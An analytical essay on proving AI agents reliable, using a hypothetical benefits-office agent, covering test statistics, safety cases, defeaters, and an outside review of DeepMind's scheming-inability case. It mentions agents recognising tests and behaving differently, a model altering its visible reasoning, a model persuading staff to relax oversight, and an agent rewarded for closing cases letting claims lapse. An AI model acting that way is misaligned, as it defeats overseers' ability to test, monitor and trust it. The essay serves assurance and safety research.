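
Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports the objection that some human drivers are distracted or drive old cars, so comparing Waymo's cars with human drivers may mainly show the value of automatic emergency braking. This objection matters for judging the driving software, but it matters less to pedestrians because they encounter the drivers and cars that are actually on the road.

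Waymo hasn't driven enough miles to show whether it causes fewer deaths than human drivers. At the rate RAND used, human drivers would have caused only about three deaths over the same distance, so even a record with no deaths would fall just short of the 95% standard. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* notes that Waymo doesn't yet have enough miles to analyse fatal crashes separately.

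The comparison also doesn't show how the cars perform on other roads, because it covers only surface streets. Waymo paused its freeway service in May 2026 after cars tried to drive through construction sites, recalled 3,800 vehicles in June, and returned to freeways in July, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the cars from the state's freeways as an "imminent hazard". Three of them had entered an active construction zone, and another had tried to pass a police car that was slowing traffic. Waymo can still operate on California's surface streets, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026).

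Waymo's record on surface streets may be as good as it claims, but it doesn't show how the cars handle freeway construction zones. Counting crashes would also have missed the problem, because Waymo says the construction-zone incidents involved no collision. Scripps News' *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* mentions a CNN analysis that found hundreds of alleged dangerous manoeuvres, such as running red lights, which Waymo described as largely isolated incidents. Similarly, a benefits office that counted only successful appeals would miss every claimant who was wrongly suspended and never appealed.

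The IIHS could calculate a crash rate only because Waymo voluntarily publishes its driverless mileage, which other companies don't have to disclose. Such records hardly exist for AI agents. Pan and colleagues say that collections of incident reports can help classify failures but can't yield a failure rate, because nobody has recorded how many tasks the agents performed.

### Claiming more from fewer tests

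An office that can't run 30,000 trials may still be able to support its claim, but only by adding an assumption.

Conservative Bayesian inference adds confidence from before the test. Let θ be the office's prior confidence that the agent's failure rate is no higher than some very low value ε. The office doesn't have to say how likely every other rate is. Instead, it makes the assumptions least favourable to the agent. If the agent is as good as hoped, its rate is exactly ε, and if it isn't, its rate is only just above the target p*, where a bad agent is hardest to detect. After n clean trials, the office's confidence that the rate is no higher than p* is at least:

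θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [ θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p*)ⁿ ]

For a target of 1 in 10,000 and an ε of 1 in 100,000, the number of clean trials that the office needs to be 95% confident depends heavily on θ:

| Prior confidence θ | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 57,100 |
| 50% | 32,700 |
| 80% | 17,300 |
| 90% | 8,300 |

An office that starts out 90% confident needs about a quarter as many trials as one that starts out undecided, so its argument depends mostly on that initial confidence. For conventional software, engineers might justify it with a mathematical proof or a close inspection of the code, but nobody can inspect a language model that way. The office could, however, inspect a simple separate program that blocks every suspension without a recorded identity check, which would justify some confidence about that one kind of error.

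Another approach is to test mainly the cases where failure is most likely or most severe. Pan and colleagues recommend this because random testing may rarely reach the conditions that account for most of the risk. They describe three ways to speed up testing: running more tasks, feeding in errors or hostile inputs, and making the environment harsher, for instance with tool faults.

Suppose 1% of the invented caseload consists of claimants who share a name with somebody else in the payroll database. If wrongful suspensions occur only in this group, 300 clean trials within it put an upper limit of 1% on the group's failure rate, and so a limit of 1% of 1%, or 1 in 10,000, on the rate for the whole caseload. The office needs 99% fewer trials this way, but only if it assumes that the other files never produce a wrongful suspension. Without that assumption, it would have to test the ordinary files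 too and would again need more than 30,000 trials. The office must also know the group's size. If 3% of claimants share a name, the limit for the whole caseload triples.

This kind of testing is still worthwhile when the assumption is doubtful, because it finds failures sooner, but it doesn't by itself produce a failure rate for the whole caseload.

A tester can also extrapolate from near misses. A model may respond to the same input in different ways, so one acceptable response doesn't show that the input is safe. The model might respond badly once in 1,000 attempts. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) therefore estimates the probability of a bad response for each input, then uses the highest of these probabilities to project how the maximum will grow as the number of inputs increases.

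For example, suppose repeated runs of the benefits agent show that the worst file in 100 leads to a wrongful suspension with a probability of 10⁻⁴, and the worst file in 1,000 with a probability of 10⁻³. The exponent has shrunk to three-quarters of its size. Under the pattern that Jones and colleagues found, it should shrink by the same factor for each further tenfold increase in files. The worst file in 10,000 would then have an exponent of −2.25, a probability of about 0.6%, and the worst in 100,000 an exponent of about −1.7, a probability of about 2%. If the office had run each of the first 1,000 files only once, it would probably have seen no failure at all. (Jones and colleagues fit the trend to the ten highest values, not to two.)

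The method was tested on Anthropic models that are now several generations old. One experiment used 100 to 1,000 requests for instructions for making dangerous substances to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, while a simpler method was too low 72% of the time. But a factor of ten is the difference between 1 wrongful suspension in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000, so a forecast like this is more useful as a warning than as proof that an agent meets its target.

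The method assumes that the trend continues beyond the data and that future inputs come from the same source as the test inputs. Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when users change their behaviour. The method can also take a lot of computation. In most of their experiments, they could read the probability of a particular response directly from the model's calculations, but for an agent that takes twenty steps before it decides, the office would probably have to repeat the whole task thousands of times per file.

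### When the record expires

A test record describes the agent that produced it. Pan and colleagues say that this evidence "expires" when the model, the documents it draws on or its tools change, so their requalification rule requires the operator to record each change and retest whatever it affects.

They extend the rule to agents that modify themselves, for example by turning experience into lasting changes to their own settings. The operator should treat each change the agent keeps like a repair to a machine, giving it a version number, having it independently tested, and comparing the failure record before and after it. A person should confirm any change with serious consequences.

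The rule is sensible, but it is hard to tell which parts a change affects. If the payroll supplier renames a field, the office can probably retest only the files that use that field. If the developer replaces the language model, any decision could change, and the count of clean trials should go back to zero.

Frequent updates can make some claims impossible to support from live use. Suppose the benefits agent makes 10,000 decisions a month and the developer replaces the model every two months. No version completes more than 20,000 decisions, so even a perfect record only supports an upper limit of 1.5 errors in 10,000 decisions. The office could count some of the old version's record towards the new version, as prior confidence θ, but it would be assuming that the update did no harm.

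Comparing failures before and after an update is also slow when failures are rare. If an update doubled wrongful suspensions from one a month to two, the office would need about two years of records from before the update and another two from after it to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase.

A test record can become out of date even if the agent has not changed. A new law may change who is entitled to the benefit, a factory closure may bring in claimants with redundancy payments, a kind of case the agent has never handled, and fraudsters may learn what the agent misses.

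### What more tests cannot fix

The office is uncertain about its agent because it has tested the agent on only a limited number of files, and because those files may not resemble the ones it will handle in use. More tests of the same kind reduce only the first source of uncertainty.

Let s be the share of live files of a kind that the tests left out, and q the failure rate on those files. The upper limit on the overall failure rate is then about:

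(1 − s) × 3/n + s × q

Suppose the tests left out self-employed claimants, who make up 0.5% of the caseload. The office has no evidence about q, the failure rate among these claimants, so in the worst case it is 1. After 30,000 clean trials, the upper limit on the overall failure rate is 0.51%, or about 1 in 200. After 300,000, it is still 0.50%, because the added trials also leave out self-employed claimants, who are the main risk. If the agent can tell tests from real use, the problem extends to the whole caseload, because every test file then differs from live files in a way that may affect the decision.

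Assuming that q is 1 is very pessimistic, and an office might reasonably argue for a lower figure. It would have to base that argument on what it knows about self-employed claimants and the agent, because the 30,000 trials provide no evidence about q. It could also reduce s by sending every self-employed claimant's file to a caseworker, or test 300 such files, which would put an upper limit of 1% on q if the agent made no mistakes.

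To find kinds of file that nobody has thought of, the office could run the agent on live claims while caseworkers still make the actual decisions. At 10,000 claims a month, it would have 30,000 trials after three months, including any unusual files that arrived in that time. But claimants wouldn't receive the agent's letters or requests for documents, so the office wouldn't see how they respond or what the agent does with their replies.

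## Assurance cases: from test results to an argued claim

By now the hypothetical benefits office may have a long run of clean trials, a set of flip rates, a red team's report and several alignment evaluations. Each result concerns a different kind of failure, so a minister can't add them up to learn whether eligible people will keep their payments. An assurance case connects the results in a single argument. Engineers call it a safety case when the argument is about safety.

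*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into four parts: the objectives the system must meet, the scope within which the argument holds, the arguments, and the evidence. The starting assumption is that the system is unsafe until someone argues convincingly that it is safe. A missing test therefore counts against the system, whereas a reader of a test report may never notice the gap.

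### From reactors and oil platforms to aircraft

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the first formal safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Other dangerous industries mostly showed they were safe by following design rules. According to Buhl and colleagues, accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s discredited this approach, because a company could follow every rule without studying how its plant might fail.

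On 6 July 1988, a disaster on the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea killed 167 people. The first of the Cullen Inquiry's 106 recommendations, quoted in Thompson and Taylor's *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?* (2018), was to require operators to submit a safety case for each installation. Regulations of 1992 put this into effect, according to HSE's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995). *Exploring the Role and Content of the Safety Case* (Conlin, Brabazon and Lee, 2003), which draws on advice to the inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash, describes the same division of labour across the major-hazard industries, in which the regulator sets the goal and the company has to demonstrate that it has effective means of meeting it.

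Military aviation also uses safety cases, and the best-known warning about them comes from one of its accidents. In 2006, an RAF Nimrod that had a safety case caught fire over Afghanistan when leaking fuel touched a hot pipe, killing all 14 people on board. Haddon-Cave (2017) describes the accident in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*.

### Test reports, checklists and certificates

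Suppose the benefits office has four documents about its agent. The test report shows no wrongful suspensions in 3,000 old files. The checklist records that somebody ran the surname test. The certificate shows that the agent is approved until 31 December. Only the assurance case has to explain why the result on 3,000 old files is evidence of how the agent will treat next month's claimants.

Buhl and colleagues insist that a safety case contain an argument about outcomes, because a developer can complete every step on a checklist and still end up with a dangerous system. A safety case also differs from a certificate, which records somebody's decision. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins note in *Safety Cases* that in British defence, nuclear power and rail, a new system needs a safety case before it can be certified.

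### Parts and notations

*Annexe 5*, guidance from Britain's data-protection regulator, the ICO, describes the usual components of an assurance case. A claim states a property of the system. Evidence is recorded material, such as test results, and an argument explains why it supports the claim. Context defines the claim's scope and terms. An assumption is a statement accepted as true without further support.

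The ICO's example is the claim that a system is "sufficiently robust". The argument is that the developer trained it on perturbed and adversarial examples, and the evidence is documentation of that training. The example is clear, but the argument is weak because it infers how the system behaves from how it was trained. The larger model that Chen and colleagues trained under noise still did much worse with noise than without it. Tests of the finished system would support the claim much better.

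Engineers usually draw an assurance case as a diagram in one of two notations. In Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), claims are "goals", evidence appears as "solutions", and a "strategy" explains how a goal breaks down into smaller ones. Context and assumptions have their own symbols. Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE) has only the three elements in its name. In CAE, an "argument" is the single step from evidence to a claim, while GSN users use the word for the whole hierarchy.

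A diagram makes it easy to spot a missing step that readers could easily overlook in prose. For example, Feakins and colleagues criticise a published CAE case in which the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks rests directly on evidence, with no argument connecting the two.

### A case for the benefits agent

The top claim of the invented case is that the agent wrongly suspends fewer than 1 in 1,000 eligible claimants within its operating envelope. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends that a top claim also identify the system and model versions, the tasks, the tools, the agent's authority and the criteria for acceptable risk.

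The first is the period the limit covers, since the agent checks every claimant monthly. If the limit applies to each month, about 1 eligible claimant in 84 could still wrongly lose a payment over a year. If it applies to the whole year, the agent may err in only about 1 decision in 12,000. The office in this example applies the limit to each month.

It also has to define a wrongful suspension. Here, a suspension is wrongful only if an eligible person does not receive their money at the payment run, so one reversed before then does not count.

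The office could instead have claimed that the agent wrongly suspends no more people than caseworkers do. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists such comparative arguments among the common types. This argument requires the caseworkers' error rate, which few offices have measured.

The case breaks the top claim into six sub-claims. The reasoning is that a live file may resemble the tested files, differ from them in details that shouldn't matter, differ in details that should, or contain something planted to mislead the agent. If the agent handles all four kinds of file well and behaves in use as it did in tests, it will rarely suspend the wrong person, and a later check can catch most of the remaining errors.

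| Sub-claim | Evidence | Inference it needs | Gap that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Errors on representative files are rare | Trials on a random sample of past files, marked by caseworkers | Next month's files will be like the sample, and the markers recognise errors | New kinds of claimant, such as workers from a factory that has just closed |
| 2. Irrelevant details do not change decisions | Matched perturbation tests with an equivalence margin | Changes on the list stand in for those that nobody listed | Untested combinations, and disputes over what is irrelevant |
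| 3. Relevant details do change decisions | Matched pairs in which one fact alters the right answer | The agent responds to the fact in whatever form it arrives | Facts in unusual documents, or facts that conflict |
| 4. The agent resists manipulation | Adversarial tests through letters, scans and database notes | Real attackers have no more skill, access or attempts than the testers | New attacks and untested channels |
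| 5. Conduct in use matches conduct in tests | Alignment evaluations with and without signs of a test, and a trial alongside caseworkers | The agent can't recognise tests, or acts the same when it does | Temptations that arise only in use |
| 6. Staff catch and reverse wrongful suspensions in time | Wrongful suspensions planted among real ones, and the time staff take to reverse them | Staff catch the agent's own errors as often as planted ones | Errors that mislead the staff as well |

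*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) works through a case for a coding agent at an imaginary company and distinguishes two kinds of step that the office's case also uses. Decomposition splits one claim into several, as the office did with its top claim. Substitution replaces a claim with one about something easier to test, as when the office uses old files instead of live ones. A "warrant" states what each step depends on, and the third column of the table lists the warrants for the office's substitutions. Most of the doubt about the office's case concerns these warrants, because the old files may differ from the live ones even if the trials are flawless.

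Writing the case out also shows that an agent that never suspends anybody would fully satisfy the top claim, so the office needs a separate claim that the agent stops fraudulent payments. The fraudster who uses a hidden sentence to keep receiving payments belongs under that separate claim. For the top claim, the attacker who matters is someone like the landlord who wants a tenant's payment stopped. Similarly, the most important pairs for sub-claim 3 are those in which new evidence clears the claimant, for example by proving that the undeclared wages belong to someone else with the same name.

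The top claim can also be true while the agent treats a small group badly. Suppose 2% of eligible claimants send machine-translated letters and the agent wrongly suspends 4% of them each month. These suspensions add only 0.08 percentage points to the overall rate, which stays below the 0.1% limit if errors elsewhere are rare enough. The matched tests under sub-claim 2 would probably expose the problem, but the case as written doesn't require the office to act on it. A fairer top claim would set a limit for each group as well as for the whole caseload.

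### Without the last sub-claim

Sub-claim 6 is currently false because no caseworker reviews a suspension before the payment run and an appeal comes too late. The office can add that review, or drop the sub-claim and set stricter requirements for the agent.

Let e be the share of eligible claimants whom the agent wrongly decides to suspend in a month, and c the share of those decisions that staff reverse before the payment run. The top claim then requires:

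e × (1 − c) < 0.001

The table gives the highest e that the top claim allows for several values of c, and the tests that would support each figure with 95% confidence if nothing went wrong in them:

| Share caught in time (c) | Highest allowed error rate (e) | Clean trials of the agent | Planted errors that staff must catch without a miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.1% | about 3,000 | none |
| 50% | 0.2% | about 1,500 | 5 |
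| 90% | 1% | about 300 | 29 |
| 99% | 10% | about 30 | 299 |

The office needs about 330 tests in all if a review catches 90% of errors, and about 3,000 if there is no review. This slightly overstates the saving, because either of two 95% limits can be wrong, so we can be sure of only about 90% confidence in both together. The review also covers files that nobody thought of testing, so a weakness under sub-claim 5 does less harm. If the office drops the review, errors from every gap in the first five rows reach claimants directly.

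The calculation is valid only if staff catch the agent's real errors as often as the planted ones. If the payroll database is a month out of date, a caseworker who consults the same database will approve the same wrongful suspension. Staff might then catch 29 of 29 planted errors and none of the errors caused by outdated data. Telephoning the employer would be a better check because it gives staff information that the agent didn't have, although it takes longer.

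### Combining evidence of different strengths

Sub-claims 1 and 6 in the office's case may also share a hidden weakness. If the caseworkers who marked the test files also review live suspensions and have misread a rule, they will approve the agent's error in both places, and the office will count one opinion as two pieces of evidence. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* warns against pooling evidence without considering this kind of dependence.

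*Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (Huang, 2026) measured how far several checking methods overlap on 456 recorded runs of a telephone company's customer service agent. The benchmark's scoring, which looks at the final outcome, failed 231 runs. A program that compared the whole record of each run with company rules flagged another 160. In one run that the benchmark passed, the agent read that a line's contract had ended and restored the line anyway.

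A simplified check of whether the facts on record supported each action brought the total of flagged runs to 401, and a monitor that tries to predict failure partway through a run brought it to 407. A flag does not necessarily indicate a serious failure, and Huang does not treat the 49 unflagged runs as proof of compliance. The monitor and the benchmark agreed on 161 runs, whereas about 93 would be expected if the two were independent. Huang attributes the higher agreement to labels that the two share, which weakens it as confirmation.

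Huang also proposes a ledger that records how strong each piece of evidence is. Some results are exact, some hold only for a named set of tests, some put a limit on a risk, and others are only descriptive. Each requirement then counts as established, addressed but not established, or unaddressed. For the benefits agent, a separate program that blocks any suspension without a recorded identity check would give an exact result, provided every suspension has to pass through it. Because such a program can only block actions, it could not ensure that the agent asks for documents when it should. A low flip rate would hold only for the files and changes in the test.

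### The BIG argument

The review changed how reliable the agent had to be, although the model stayed the same. This is the main reason to start a case from the system in its setting, as *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) does. BIG stands for balanced, integrated and grounded. A balanced case considers safety alongside other ethical concerns, such as privacy and equity. An integrated case links the social, technical and ethical arguments so that a reader can trace how they depend on each other. A grounded case follows long-established safety practice, for example by paying attention to context and matching effort to risk.

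The argument has layers, each of which sets requirements for the one below:

1. Ethics: whether this use of the system is acceptable, considering who benefits and who bears the risk.
2. The system in its setting: what can go wrong when the AI, the people and the procedures work together, and how the whole arrangement controls it.
3. The model: whether it meets the requirements that the system places on it. The argument differs between a model built for one purpose and a general-purpose model.

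In the benefits example, the second layer contains the payment run, the rent date, the length of an appeal and the staff review. The office can use these to work out that it can accept model errors in up to 1% of cases with the review and 0.1% without it. An office that started with the model would know that the model agreed with caseworkers on 98% of files, but could not tell whether that was enough.

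This order is harder to follow when the developer of a general-purpose model doesn't know where customers will use it. The University of York's *The BIG Argument* presents the approach as also suitable for such models. The developer would have to argue that the model has some general properties, such as resistance to planted instructions, and each customer would have to show that those properties are sufficient in its own setting. The benefits office can show this only if the developer publishes enough detail about versions, tests and safeguards.

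### How safety cases reached frontier AI

In 2024, Clymer and colleagues, in *Safety Cases*, and then Buhl and colleagues proposed safety cases for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. Both justified the idea by its use in other industries. The UK's AI Security Institute made safety cases a research topic the same year, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind refer to them in their safety frameworks. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI called them an "aspirational north star" in September 2026 and acknowledged that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power would be hard. By November it listed them among its new processes, in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

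Buhl and colleagues sketch a case with a far more ambitious target than the benefits office's. They set a limit of one in ten million per year on the chance that the system causes an event with at least 1,000 deaths. No feasible number of trials could show directly that a system meets this limit, so such a case has to rest on reasons why the harm won't occur.

An inability argument holds that the system isn't capable of causing the harm. This argument can't rule out wrongful suspensions by the benefits agent, since suspending payments is its job. It can rule out some narrower harms. For example, the agent can't send a repayment demand if it has no tool for doing so. For a general model, the evidence comes from adversarial testing, in which testers try as hard as they can to make the model show the dangerous capability. Matched perturbation tests show whether a failure depends on the format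 of the question, as GPT-5.2's did in the asthma case. A tester who saw only its forced-letter answers might have concluded that the model lacked the ability. Buhl and colleagues expect inability arguments to stop working as models improve.

A control argument is that safeguards would prevent the harm even if the system tried to cause it. Its appeal is that it doesn't depend on the agent's intentions. Adversarial testing supports it when the testers attack the safeguards as well as the model, as in Anthropic's browsing test, where no attack succeeded once the safeguards were on. Other evidence of this type comes from planting errors to test the benefits office's review, and from disturbing the agent's environment, for instance by taking the identity-check service offline to see whether the block on suspensions still works.

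In the third type, the trustworthiness argument, the developer claims that the system could cause the harm but reliably doesn't. Trials on representative files, matched perturbation tests and alignment evaluations all support this claim, but they only show how the agent behaves during testing, and an agent that recognises tests may behave differently elsewhere. A developer can also argue by deference, relying on other AI systems that have judged the first one safe, but this raises the same question of whether those systems are trustworthy.

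Sensitivity analysis can test the case itself, though it supports none of these directly. If the benefits office assumes that staff catch 80% of the agent's errors instead of 90%, the highest agent error rate it can tolerate falls from 1% to 0.5%. Few other assumptions in the case are likely to matter as much.

OpenAI depends heavily on sandboxing and monitoring during training, and alignment and system-level controls become more important as a model gains wider access. This is a sensible response to what each stage allows, but it means that trustworthiness, which is hard to demonstrate, matters more just as the model can do more damage.

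Clymer and colleagues rated sixteen component arguments for how soon developers could make them, how much confidence they could give at best, and how well they would apply to very powerful systems. None got full marks on all three. One of the best relied on reading the reasoning that a model writes down. That argument is probably weaker now if GPT-6 Astra can alter its visible reasoning, as Transformer reports.

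Feakins and colleagues object that most of this work concentrates on release, when a developer tests a finished model, finds nothing bad enough to block its release, and argues that it is safe. By contrast, they argue, the case for certifying an aircraft engine depends on design decisions made long before testing, as well as on tests such as firing birds into the engine. Their worked example, in GSN, covers a model that deceives its developers and one that helps to make weapons of mass destruction. For each hazard, they call for controls during development, at deployment and afterwards.

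The criticism applies less to Buhl and colleagues, who recommend starting the case during development and updating it after release. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) explains that updating is difficult for agents because traditional cases assume a fairly stable system, stable evidence and changes that people manage, and an agent can violate all three assumptions. The comparison with engines is also limited, because an engineer can calculate how a thicker blade will behave, but nobody can predict as well how a model will behave after a change in training. Evidence from development therefore proves less for a model than for an engine.

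Training records can still reveal what tests miss. For the version of the benefits agent that let claims lapse, the records would have shown that its developer rewarded it for closing cases.

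## How an assurance case is challenged and reviewed

The invented benefits office wrote its own assurance case, so the people who found the argument convincing also wanted to use the agent. Someone testing the case looks for defeaters, which are specific reasons to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence, or the inference from the evidence to the claim. "AI can't be trusted" is too vague to count as a defeater because the office couldn't investigate it.

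Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, distinguish three types by their target. For the benefits agent, they might look like this:

- A rebutting defeater attacks a claim. The office says that irrelevant details don't change decisions, but a caseworker finds 12 payments that the agent suspended and then continued once she had retyped the same letters.
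- An undermining defeater attacks the evidence. The caseworkers who marked the 3,000 trial files could see the agent's decisions while they worked, and may have talked themselves into agreeing.
- An undercutting defeater attacks the inference. The trials were sound, but every file dates from before a local factory closed, so they reveal little about next month's claimants. An agent that recognises tests would undercut the inference in the same way.

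The type determines the remedy. In the first example, the office would have to repair the agent or withdraw the claim. In the second, it would need to have the files marked again, and in the third, it would need to collect newer files.

### Assurance 2.0

Assurance 2.0, a method developed by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, makes the search for defeaters a separate stage. The team first builds a positive case, in which evidence supports the top claim through logically valid steps. It then builds a negative case by looking for defeaters and trying to settle each one. Finally, it lists the doubts that remain and decides whether they are acceptable.

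The argument stands if the evidence refutes a defeater, but if the evidence confirms it, the team has to change the system or the argument. Until the team has refuted the defeater or made the change, the challenged claim counts as unsupported, and so does every claim above it. Under this strict rule, a single open question about who marked the trial files would leave the benefits office without a supported top claim, however good its other evidence was.

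Barrett et al. suggest that the team that wrote the case look for flaws first, then colleagues who had no part in writing it, then outsiders. Reviewers can imagine that the case has failed and ask what the most likely reason is, or check whether a key term changes meaning. For example, if the benefits office's trial report used "wrongful" only for suspensions that a tribunal later reversed, its low figure for wrongful suspensions would not support the top claim, which covers every eligible person who misses a payment.

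A team also needs a record of what it did about each defeater. In *Defeater Cards*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) drew on 46 papers to identify 16 things such a record should contain, grouped under who, what, when, where, why and how. A card for the marking problem might record that an auditor discovered it in March by watching two caseworkers at work, that it affects the evidence for one sub-claim, and that new markers then judged 300 of the files without seeing the agent's decisions. It would also record any remaining doubt, for example that both groups of markers learned the rules from the same manual. Gohar and colleagues want teams to keep rejected challenges too, because an auditor can learn as much from them as from accepted ones. They have tried the cards on two case studies but have not yet tested them with users.

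Under Assurance 2.0, someone must assess the risk from each remaining doubt and explicitly accept it. This can be difficult when the assurance case is for an AI system. Barrett and colleagues examined a safety case template that relies on monitoring to catch new kinds of cyberattack after a model's release. If some doubt remains about the monitoring, the developer has to estimate the likelihood and harm of attacks that nobody has yet imagined.

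### Putting a number on confidence

Suppose the benefits office drops the staff review and is 95% confident in each of its other five sub-claims. If the sub-claims are independent, the probability that all five are true is:

0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77

If they aren't independent, the probability is still at least:

1 − 5 × 0.05 = 0.75

This is because the chance that at least one is false can't exceed the sum of the separate chances. Barrett and colleagues say this lower bound assumes independence, but it holds without that assumption. At the other extreme, if a single shared doubt underlies all five, the probability that all five are true is 95%.

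These figures all leave out any doubt about whether the top claim would be true if all five sub-claims were. If the office is also 95% confident that it would be, the 77% falls to about 74% and the 75% to about 70%.

Barrett and colleagues applied this arithmetic to a small fragment of a case about cyberattacks. To be 95% confident in the fragment's conclusion, a developer would need about 99.3% confidence in each of its seven components, and a whole case has many more. The calculated confidence also usually falls if the office splits one vague claim into three precise ones, because there are more claims to doubt, even though the argument has improved. Bloomfield and Rushby let an analyst adjust the figure by hand to compensate, but the result then depends partly on the analyst.

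Graydon and Holloway, whose study Barrett and colleagues summarise, object to such methods more generally. They found that proponents usually illustrate a method with examples instead of testing it in experiments or against historical cases, and that some methods give implausible results. They concluded that the methods need more validation before anyone uses them to help justify a critical system. The 77% confidence figure here is the product of five judgements, but its precision can lead readers to mistake it for a measurement.

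Bloomfield and Rushby reply that Assurance 2.0 calculates a figure only after the argument has survived challenge, and that its method errs on the low side. But they concede much of the objection when they say that the figures mean little in absolute terms and are useful mainly for comparison, such as finding where more work would help most. Practitioners seem to share this objection. In one interview study, 13 of 19 practitioners viewed quantitative methods negatively and one viewed them positively.

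Subjective logic addresses part of the problem, although its proponents don't present it as a reply to Graydon and Holloway. It divides an opinion about a claim into belief b, disbelief d and uncertainty u, which add up to 1. Herd, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments*, give the usual way to calculate them from r observations for the claim and s against it:

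b = r/(r + s + 2), d = s/(r + s + 2), u = 2/(r + s + 2)

With no observations, the opinion is (0, 0, 1). With 49 for and 49 against, it is (0.49, 0.49, 0.02). A single probability would be 50% in both cases, hiding the difference between an office that hasn't gathered evidence and one whose evidence conflicts.

Herd and colleagues also assign an opinion to each inference. In their example, a small argument with three pieces of evidence, they gave every inference a belief of 0.95 and an uncertainty of 0.05. Even with complete belief in all the evidence, the top claim had a belief of only 0.86 and an uncertainty of 0.14. With weaker and partly conflicting evidence, belief fell to 0.74, with 0.05 disbelief and 0.21 uncertainty.

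This makes doubt about the inferences visible, but someone still has to choose the 0.95. The main rules for combining opinions also assume that the pieces of evidence are independent. Herd and colleagues acknowledge that this is often false, for instance when several measurements use the same dataset. They say quantitative methods are not widely used in practice because they take effort and guidance is lacking.

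The figures can also change while a system is in use. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (Herd, Heinemann and colleagues, 2026) tests this in a simulation of a car that has to detect traffic cones. In tests before use, the detector had found 2,334 cones and missed 106. After that many observations, a few new failures would barely change the confidence given by an ordinary statistical update. The paper's method therefore raises confidence slowly while the detector stays within a set limit on missed cones, and moves some belief directly to disbelief when it exceeds the limit. The benefits office could do the same with suspensions that lack a recorded identity check. The resulting figure would be useful as an alarm, but it would no longer follow the normal rules for updating a probability.

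### Which claim the case depends on

Multiplying confidences treats every sub-claim as equally important, whereas a sensitivity analysis of the argument shows which ones matter most. The analyst assumes one leaf, a claim that rests directly on evidence, is false and checks whether the top claim still holds.

Suppose the benefits office keeps the staff review. Each month, the agent wrongly decides to suspend 0.5% of eligible claimants, and staff reverse 90% of these decisions in time. The top claim is that fewer than 0.1% wrongly lose a payment.

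| What turns out to be wrong | Agent's error rate | Errors that reach claimants | Top claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.5% | 0.05% | true |
| The agent errs on 4% of claimants with translated letters, who are 2% of the total | 0.57% | 0.057% | true |
| Claimants from a closed factory add 0.3 points of errors | 0.8% | 0.08% | true |
| Staff catch 50% of errors instead of 90% | 0.5% | 0.25% | false |
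| Old payroll records add 0.3 points of errors, which staff miss because they use the same records | 0.8% | 0.35% | false |

The case still holds if it is moderately wrong about the agent, but it fails if it is badly wrong about the staff. The factory and the old records add the same number of errors, but only the old records defeat the top claim, because they affect both the agent and its checkers. An analyst who reviewed the sub-claims one by one could easily miss this, because two of them depend on the assumption that the records are current.

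A team can use the same reasoning to decide which defeaters to investigate first. In Barrett and colleagues' cyberattack fragment, which uses invented figures, settling a doubt about how fast monitoring detects an attack would raise one confidence value from 60% to 85% and increase the overall product by 42%. Settling a doubt about whether staff would follow an emergency procedure would raise another value from 80% to 90% and increase the product by 12.5%. Barrett and colleagues would also consider how likely each defeater is to be right and how much work it would take to investigate.

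### An outside review of a Google DeepMind safety case

In 2025, Google DeepMind published a safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. It argued that the model was incapable of causing severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims that its developer didn't intend. The argument has two premises:

1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and basic situational awareness, meaning knowledge of its own circumstances and the ability to use it.
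2. The model lacks at least one of the two.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true. DeepMind supported the first premise with threat modelling, expert opinion and an analogy with human employees, and the second with five tests of stealth and eleven tests of situational awareness.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026) examined this argument with Assurance 2.0. Six reviewers spent about four person-months on it. Each read the case alone before discussing it, so that they wouldn't all settle on the same criticisms. They then checked the published diagram against the rules of the Claims-Arguments-Evidence notation. Two of them took one branch each, labelled every claim or step they doubted, and criticised each other's work. Finally, the team wrote three counter-cases, which are structured arguments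 that the case did not justify its conclusion.

The published list contains 20 defeaters, 10 of which DeepMind had already noted. The most basic new one concerns the top claim in DeepMind's diagram, that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned". The claim covers every kind of misalignment, but the argument for it covers only scheming. The reviewers also couldn't find a definition of severe harm or tell whether "the model" included its tools and memory. They recommended narrowing the claim or adding arguments for everything else it covers.

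The first premise has several defeaters. A model without situational awareness might find the information it needs in its instructions, and a model without stealth might persuade staff to relax their oversight. If either is possible, showing that the model lacks one of the two abilities is not enough, so the reviewers recommended that DeepMind show that the model lacks both.

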